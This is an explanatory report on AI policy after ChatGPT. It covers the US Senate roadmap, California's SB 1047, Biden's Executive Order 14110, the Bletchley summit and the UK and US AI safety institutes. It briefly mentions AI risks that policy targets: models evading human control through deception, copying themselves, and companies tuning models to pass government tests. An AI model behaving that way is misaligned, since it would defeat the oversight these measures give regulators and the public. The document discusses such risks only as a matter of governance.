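On 15 May 2024, the four organisers published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On regulation, they mostly asked committees to consider when developers should have to test a model before release, whether liability law needed changing, how to label AI-generated content, and what to do about copyright and elections. The senators supported a national privacy law but did not draft one. They took no position on the licensing agency that Altman had proposed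 a year earlier.

### What stopped a general law

Party division was an obstacle, particularly because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. In October 2023 Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, warned that "rushing to regulate" could harm innovation and American leadership, and asked instead for a "measured approach" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, 2023). The following March, a Republican-led House subcommittee held the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

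Still, party differences don't explain why the Senate could not pass a bill of its own. Hawley wanted tougher rules than many Democrats did, and a fellow Republican blocked him. Evidence from the states also suggests a fairly mild party divide. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, whom Grossmann (2025) interviewed in *Making AI policy*, studied state bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more interested in bills to protect consumers, but both parties supported bills to use AI for economic development. His data end at about the time of ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the attention that followed widened the party divide.

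The committee system also made a general law harder to pass. On the morning of Altman's testimony, Alex Padilla went back and forth between that hearing and another on the government's own use of AI. Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes how, in the week of the first forum, Blumenthal and Hawley explained their plan in one committee while the Senate Commerce Committee examined consumer-protection bills. A law that covered licensing, privacy, export controls and copyright would have needed these committees to cooperate. Congressional leaders can force such cooperation. Schumer and Young had helped to do so for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, although that law mainly handed out money, which is easier to agree on than new duties. Schumer's AI roadmap sent the difficult questions back to the separate committees.

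Lobbying on AI grew quickly. OpenSecrets, a group that compiles federal disclosures, counted 158 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted over 3,400 individual lobbyists in 2023, more than twice the number a year earlier. These figures include universities and other bodies that wanted different things from the technology companies, and they count an organisation even if AI was a small part of its work. They are not evidence that lobbyists stopped a particular bill, and no general AI bill came close to a vote in Congress.

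Fear of losing to China influenced what senators thought possible. Blumenthal rejected a pause because rival countries would carry on, and Altman named slowing American companies as one danger of a new agency. But the same fear could also support regulation, such as the plan's export controls. It is a good explanation for why Congress never seriously considered a halt, but a much weaker one for why Congress didn't require audits or labels on AI-generated images, since neither would obviously have helped China.

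Congress probably failed to pass a general AI law mainly because members disagreed about which harm to address. At the first hearing, senators raised job losses, cloned voices, stolen songs, election lies, failing local newspapers, children's safety, neglected languages and drones that choose their own targets. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Each concern had a different victim, remedy and set of opponents. In April 2025 the next Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which addressed a harm with a clear victim and a remedy that both parties understood. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

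*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard analysis of 150 AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, also describes a fragmented legislative environment. Members could act on AI by supporting one of the many narrow bills, without settling the dispute over a general law.

### Did the large companies gain from the window?

Khanal and colleagues argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that the attention around ChatGPT strengthened the companies it was directed at. They add a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three streams of problems, proposals and politics. The largest companies dominate the technology stream because they own the digital infrastructure and platforms, and this dominance gives them influence over the other three. Khanal and colleagues think the companies use this influence mainly to serve themselves rather than to promote innovation.

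Altman's testimony fits the argument quite well. He described the danger, proposed the agency, suggested what it should test for, and offered to send Kennedy a longer list. Marcus warned at the same hearing that burdensome rules could keep small competitors out while achieving little else. Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. That would protect small companies but might also make it harder for one of them to become a leader.

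In the companies' defence, Congress needed people who knew how the systems worked, and only OpenAI could say how it had tested GPT-4. Blumenthal thought that companies would "run circles" around an agency without scientific expertise. The companies also did not get everything they asked for, since Congress never voted on the licensing that Altman wanted.

Senators could have relied more on independent scientists, as Marcus urged, and needing a company's knowledge was no reason to question its chief executive in private. The lack of a licensing law is ambiguous evidence about corporate power, since a company may prefer no rules to the rules it publicly requests. But if companies' support for licensing and the failure of licensing both count as proof of that power, no outcome could count as evidence against it. A better test is how companies responded when legislators proposed a detailed bill,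 as California's did in 2024.

### California's attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

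Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected employees who raised concerns. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, so the bill was lighter in that respect than the licence Altman had recommended.

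Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly in response to criticism from Anthropic. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for false statements to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The state's attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor precautions unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

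The coalitions crossed party lines, and both included people from the AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. After the amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. So did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California. Opponents feared that developers of open models would be liable for how other people used them, and that companies would leave the state.

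In August 2024, OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risk should come from the federal government, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. It was also convenient, because the Senate's roadmap had made such an agency look very unlikely three months earlier.

The bill passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and the assembly in August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. He said any rules should be based on evidence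 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size had some merit. Altman had told Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easier to apply than a test of capabilities but less accurate, and 17 days before the veto OpenAI had released o1, which gained part of its ability from computation after training. Newsom's second objection was closer to Montgomery's case for regulating uses. That approach suits biased hiring software better than weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant. Newsom asked Li and other academics to advise him on new safeguards, and a year later he signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that relied mainly on disclosure.

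## What did the US executive order of October 2023 require?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most comprehensive US policy on AI up to that time. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Most of the order therefore consists of tasks for agencies. Its best-known part used a law from the Korean War to require developers of very large models to report to the government.

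### How ChatGPT sped up the drafting

The White House had worked on AI before ChatGPT, though without much urgency. In October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 73 pages of non-binding principles. Diamond reports in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that even then, people who advised the White House on AI policy worried that the subject was getting too little attention.

In spring 2023 Biden watched an aide ask ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond dates this to early April, but a *Wired* profile of Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, puts her demonstration in March, according to an excerpt in the newsletter Ben's Bites. By June senior officials were meeting two or three times a week. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said of AI policy that "you've got to measure time in weeks".

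His deputy, Bruce Reed, was in charge of the strategy. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues to the White House that spring, and came to think that the public might not be worried enough. Barack Obama also helped with the draft, aides told Landers and Barr for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023). Biden asked for his help in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*. In August, Prabhakar promised that new safeguards would come "fast" in an interview carried by Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023). The last review in the Oval Office, four days before the signing, took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30.

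People close to the work attributed much of this speed to ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told CNN that ChatGPT had managed to "democratize the fear" and that Congress and the White House then "went into high gear". He had left the White House in summer 2022, so he had less reason than serving officials to flatter the administration.

These accounts are good evidence about the order's timing and the president's interest. They are weaker evidence about where its contents came from, except for the labelling of AI-generated material. Reed told Boak and O'Brien (2023, *Biden signing new AI order*) that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The prospect of such fakes led Biden to prioritize labelling.

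### Reports from the largest developers

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He used a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Congress passed the act in 1950 so that presidents could secure supplies for the military.

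*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if the company adds safeguards to the version it sells.

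A developer can't know in advance whether a model will meet that description, so the order supplied a numerical test until Commerce wrote a better one. It had these parts:

- A model counted if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, counted above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.
- A computing cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

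A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the order covered facilities that could train a reportable model in weeks. Their owners had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained, even if they trained no models themselves.

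Developers also had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from intruders. They had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had written guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any tests a company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

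These were duties to report. No company needed the government's approval to train or release a model, and a company that reported alarming results could still go ahead unless another law prevented it. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes a mandate for large developers to share their safety tests, which is accurate but easy to misread as a duty to run tests. Under the interim wording, developers had to report only the results of tests "the company has conducted". The order was much weaker than the licensing that Sam Altman had recommended to the Senate in May, although it made part of the companies' July promise to share information a legal obligation.

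A separate provision dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad for this provision.

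### The proposed Commerce rule

Commerce began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House announced that month that the reporting had started, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The law required the answers to be kept confidential.

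The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then drafted a permanent reporting system, which it published on 11 September 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or the purchase of a large computing cluster. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

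The bureau kept the general threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the test for clusters by raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Its broad definition of training included the later stages in which developers refine a model with human feedback.

Because the Defense Production Act concerns national defence, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to explain why a chatbot developer's test results were a defence matter. It argued that arms makers and cybersecurity firms would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage, and what an enemy could do with them. It called the information "vital" for ensuring that the technology met strict standards, but the proposal contained no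 such standards. The public comment period closed on 11 October, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

### The rest of the order

Only a few of the order's pages deal with frontier models. Elsewhere, Biden told agencies to write guidance, hire people, study problems and change their own use of AI.

Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers. The White House budget office had to set minimum safeguards for government systems that affect people's rights or safety, such as testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and letting them appeal to a human. The order also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on their staff's use of generative AI. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons, and the housing department had to explain how anti-discrimination law applied to software that screens tenants. The State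 Department and the Department of Homeland Security had to speed up visas for AI specialists and review the immigration routes open to them.

The order's security tasks included studies of AI's possible use in making weapons and a report on ways to label synthetic content. Another task required agencies that fund biological research to give grants only on the condition that recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a new framework for screening orders. NIST had to write guidance on testing and safe development, and the new US AI Safety Institute later took part in that work.

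Biden could not command independent regulators in the same way. The order only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, for example, to consider using its powers to keep the AI market competitive.

Much of this was older than ChatGPT, or came from projects that were already under way when it appeared:

| Part of the order | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Agencies' own use of AI | Donald Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020; the Blueprint of October 2022 |
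| NIST guidance for generative AI | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 after two drafts in 2022 |
| Shared computing and data for researchers | Plan by the National AI Research Resource task force, January 2023 |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 |
| Reports from frontier-model developers | The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 |

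Trump's 2020 order had already directed agencies to use AI in ways that foster public trust and protect civil liberties, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. The research plan came out two months after ChatGPT, but Congress had required the task force to write one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navigating the AI Landscape*. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which existing proposals are adopted when an opportunity arises. The reporting duty is the clearest exception, since its nearest predecessor within the government was three months old.

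### What agencies had finished by January 2025

Prabhakar told Levy (2024), in *Meet the Woman Who Showed President Biden ChatGPT*, that agencies had met all the 90-day milestones. In October 2024 the White House announced that they had completed, on schedule, every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in total. Both claims were the administration's own, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, independently checked some of the requirements. It examined 13 on management and staffing that had fallen due by March 2024, and reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented them.

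Work completed under the order in 2024 included a pilot of the shared research resource (January), the budget office's rules for agencies (March), NIST's companion guide on generative AI (July) and a national security memorandum on AI (October).

These counts measure whether agencies completed the order's tasks on time, and some of the tasks were very easy. Agencies had to "consider" several measures, which they could do without adopting any. Other tasks were to propose a regulation. Commerce proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but had not finished that one a year later either. The two rules that would have put lasting duties on companies were therefore both incomplete when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His replacement order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

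### Objections at the time

Politico called the order a "111-page laundry list" that appealed to both the technology industry and its critics. In the passage quoted by Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), Politico suggested that the White House was hiding an unresolved dispute between rival factions on AI, some of them influential within the Democratic Party. This seems partly right, since labour and civil rights groups had pressed for attention to present harms and got several sections devoted to their concerns. But different agencies can work on different harms at the same time, and the president, unlike Congress, did not need a majority to agree on a single text.

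The order's breadth was a bigger problem for implementation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, saw "a huge gap between goals and reality throughout" (ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023)). Daniel Ho of Stanford pointed out that the federal government had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order*. Agencies did better on deadlines than Ho's warning suggested. Castro's complaint is harder to dismiss, partly because an executive order provides no new money. The Energy Department, for instance, had to build tools to test models for nuclear and biological dangers, but only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

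Others thought the order too weak. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, wanted the quarterly reports to reveal more about companies' tests and safety practices. It also asked for a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips in its response to the Commerce proposal, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024). But the president could not create a licensing agency without Congress, and officials said from the start that new laws would have to follow. Some outside experts were pleased with the order. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, quoted the view that the government was for once "ahead of things".

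Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, feared that the order would hold back innovation, and Senator Ted Cruz described "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The reporting duty gave little reason to worry that paperwork would keep out new firms. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in September 2024, all of them rich, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is trivial beside a training run of that size. Commerce expected the number of companies to grow unless it moved the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using compute thresholds at all.

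Critics also raised a more serious, legal objection, that Biden had stretched a wartime supply law into a general power to supervise software. The administration could point to the wording of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for studies of industry, without first declaring an emergency. Commerce had long used this power to survey other sectors. On that reading, a one-off survey of AI developers looks fairly safe. Indefinite quarterly reports, with questions about whether a model might copy itself, are further from what Congress had in mind in 1950, and the bureau's argument about arms makers explains only some of its questions. No court ruled on the objection while the order was in force.

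## What did the Bletchley summit produce?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. They issued a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to support an international scientific report. On the second day, a smaller group of governments reached a loose agreement with AI companies on testing, and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched an AI safety institute, but none of the summit's outcomes imposed legal duties.

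### From a white paper to a summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government had published a white paper that proposed neither an AI regulator nor immediate legislation. Ministers wanted existing authorities, such as those for data protection, medicines and competition, to apply a shared set of principles in their own fields.

In April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a taskforce on the most capable models, with £100 million in initial funding. They modelled it on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). At first the taskforce was supposed to research safety, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's AI industry, but by November ministers had moved the last two tasks elsewhere.

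On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. TIME reports that, after polite talk about the economy, he surprised them by asking about the risks of AI. He invited them to a summit in the autumn and persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He announced the summit and the promise of access in June.

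The New York Times traces the institute to this meeting, but the taskforce was already a month old. The meeting better explains the access promise. TIME's sources also remember Sunak asking why the three men had signed the statement on extinction risk, which was published six days after the meeting. He may have seen it early, or the sources may have confused two conversations.

Several of the people who turned the prime minister's interest into policy already had ideas. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls Nitarshan Rajkumar a leading figure behind the summit. By August 2024 he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years, so he probably started before ChatGPT came out. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic who sold his stake after taking the job. Matt Clifford, who builds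 and funds start-ups, joined for ten weeks as one of Sunak's two representatives in the summit negotiations. DeepMind's London base also gave ministers easy access to leading researchers.

Kingdon would call these people policy entrepreneurs, and Clifford described the moment much as Kingdon would have. He said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that much of what happened in 2023 followed from Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was nimble enough to use it. Clifford helped organise the summit for Sunak, so his account may give the prime minister too much credit.

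In the hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford gave MPs a more specific reason to hurry. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, and neither governments nor the companies could predict what those models would be able to do. ChatGPT had drawn ministers' attention, but the organisers were preparing for the next surprising model. It came later than they expected, at least from OpenAI, which did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

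### What the countries agreed, and what China joined

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and for some narrow systems that could also do harm. The signatories saw danger both in deliberate misuse and in models that do not do what people intend, and were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration's strongest sentence warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

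In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities. No country promised to pass a law or limit any model. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations.

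He also said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. By that standard they did well. But Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, suggested that Bletchley had been an easy case, because it is far easier for governments to agree that a technology matters than to agree on limits to it. Clifford thought the criticism was fair.

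China's signature was the hardest to get politically, mostly because of opposition in Britain. Some members of Sunak's party did not want to invite Beijing. The government thought an international discussion of AI governance would not be credible without China. When Clifford went to Beijing to prepare, he found officials and companies more willing to talk than he had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI were already worried about the same things as Western safety researchers, including models that copy themselves.

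Clifford thought the timing helped win China's agreement. In late 2023 American export controls seemed to be working, and Chinese developers felt behind. He doubted that China would have agreed even to this declaration a few months later, after Chinese confidence had begun to return.

On the second day the organisers split the meeting. Donelan chaired a session on the scientific report for ministers from every country, including China. Sunak chaired another on testing for "like-minded" governments and companies. An MP asked Clifford whether China had refused to join the testing agreement. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never intended to include China in that session. He said that security cooperation required trust, and that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad while Western ones did not serve customers in China. His claim about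 Chinese companies stopped being true in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 attracted users in the West.

### The testing agreement

Ten countries, the EU and nine companies took part in Sunak's session. Seven of the companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July. The British added Mistral, a French developer of open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of the session, describes a weaker commitment, in which participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models, and thought tests should take place before and after release. No company promised to submit a particular model, allow a minimum time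 for testing or delay a release if the results were bad. When Dawn Butler MP asked about this, Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

The agreement still meant that a company that refused to let a government test its model would at least have to explain why. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before release, relying mostly on its own staff and a few outside contractors. Clifford argued that private companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats, and that competition would make such long testing less likely.

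### A scientific report with no recommendations

The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The organisers had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind, as did Ursula von der Leyen when she called for a similar body for AI in September. Academics would write the report, advised by a panel of experts nominated by the governments. It would summarise existing research but make no policy recommendations, which made it easier for countries with very different policies to take part.

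Aaron Bell MP worried that a text needing the agreement of 28 people would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford said this was why the next summit would be in six months, not a year, and why the organisers had not relied on slower United Nations processes. Bengio's group met the deadline, publishing an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024. Thirty countries were involved, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. The first full report followed in January 2025.

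| Outcome | Who agreed to it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Stated concerns and aims, with no duties |
| Cooperation on testing | 10 countries, the EU and nine companies | Promised in general terms, with no penalty for withdrawal |
| Scientific report | 28 countries and the EU | Promised for the next summit |
| Further summits | South Korea and France, as hosts | Promised within six months and a year |
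| British AI safety institute | British government alone | Established and funded, but without a law behind it |

### Two institutes without a veto

The British institute was the taskforce under a new name, and Hogarth remained its chair. Donelan called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

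The UK's AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator". Its staff would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. If they found that a model could help someone make a weapon, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but they could not stop the release.

The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until 2030, provided the AI Safety Institute still needed it. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers and lacked the capacity to test every new model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It chose models partly by their training compute and how widely available they would be.

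Sunak announced "early or priority access" before it was clear what the phrase meant. TIME reports that officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests than a chat window does. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the officials dropped the request. The officials then worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. Under the eventual compromise, officials tested models on the companies' servers, but the companies kept no logs of the tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves.

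Clifford gave MPs a different account, saying that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights because it only needed to test models in the form the public would use. He added that an open model, which anyone can modify, would need testing in full. The principle is sensible for a chatbot, but if TIME is right, officials settled on it after the companies had turned them down.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. TIME found little evidence about whether the testing had made the models safer, because the institute often did not publish its results or what the companies had done about them. Xander Davies, who leads an institute team that tries to break models' safeguards, told The New York Times in 2026 that companies do fix problems his team reports, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

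The US government announced its own institute during the summit week and placed it in the Commerce Department. Vice President Kamala Harris gave it a task the British institute did not have, writing technical guidance for regulators on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination. Its budget was about a tenth of the British institute's. It had no agreed access to unreleased models until August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with it. Neither institute had the power to block a release.

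Policy researcher Anton Leicht considers the institutes the main success of this period. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argues that advocates of AI safety spent too much political capital on binding rules for dangers that had not yet appeared. Institutes, in his view, provoked much less opposition and could build expertise and credibility for a later political opportunity. His argument is persuasive about the politics, but companies had little reason to oppose bodies that could not give them orders, and expertise is of limited use if no such opportunity comes.

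### The codes for companies

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, the G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, which G7 leaders had begun in Japan that May. It consists of eleven voluntary actions. Much of it resembles the White House commitments of July, but the G7 added work on technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. The code set no numerical limits, and the G7 postponed deciding how to monitor companies.

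The companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it would tell whether a model was approaching a threshold and what it would do then. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies were to publish these plans before the February 2025 summit in France.

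This idea also predated the summit that adopted it. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged other leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley.

Companies that had not accepted the six-month halt proposed in the 2023 pause letter now in effect accepted a conditional one, on terms they would write themselves. A conditional promise makes more sense than a fixed pause because it depends on what a model can do. Its weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. A government institute could help with the tests but could not overrule the company.

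### Distant risks and present harms

Just before Bletchley, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, published an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that Sunak had focused on speculative dangers and the companies building frontier models, while workers and others already affected by AI had little say.

Clifford told MPs that he rejected the division of risks into long-term and short-term, since 12 months was "a long time in AI". Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technology, said reporters had greatly exaggerated the split between the two camps and pointed to the civil-society groups on the guest list. Both men also mentioned social harms when describing the summit's discussions. In one demonstration, researchers had asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked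 French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time if they were less affluent.

The organisers discussed present harms but did much less about them than about frontier risks, which got a new institute, an agreement on testing and a scientific report. People worried about bias or fake election videos were mostly told to rely on existing regulators. Mian argued that those regulators were already acting and that Parliament had just given the media regulator new powers through the Online Safety Act. But when Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chairman, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes before the coming elections, Mian did not know. Clark also pointed out that a voluntary scheme for public bodies to disclose their algorithms had produced only six reports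 in more than a year.

Clifford denied that the large companies had captured the process. He said that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the biggest developers, not small firms, had to open their models to testers. This addresses the fear that the summit would produce rules to keep out competitors, but not the worry that the government depended on the companies for access. According to TIME, British officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to risk losing access to their models.

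Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk in public. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that the summit had met its aims, but found it odd that a prime minister sought a technology owner's approval for inviting China and let Musk's predictions about the end of work go unchallenged.

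## How did ChatGPT change the rules already being written in Europe and China?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union had been working on a general law on AI for nineteen months, and China had just finished its second binding regulation on algorithms. Both governments built on this work. The EU added duties for general-purpose AI models to its draft law, which sorted AI by use. Within months, Chinese regulators wrote a new regulation for chatbots and tied it to their two existing ones.

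### A European law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each decide what changes they want. All three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, essentially a product-safety law, on 21 April 2021. It banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies selling systems for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, had to manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. For chatbots, companies only had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. Most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and the proposal had no separate rules for models without a specific purpose.

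Member states began to fill this gap before ChatGPT was released. France, which then chaired the Council, drafted a definition of general-purpose AI systems that national officials discussed on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records a new section on such systems in the position the Council adopted on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release.

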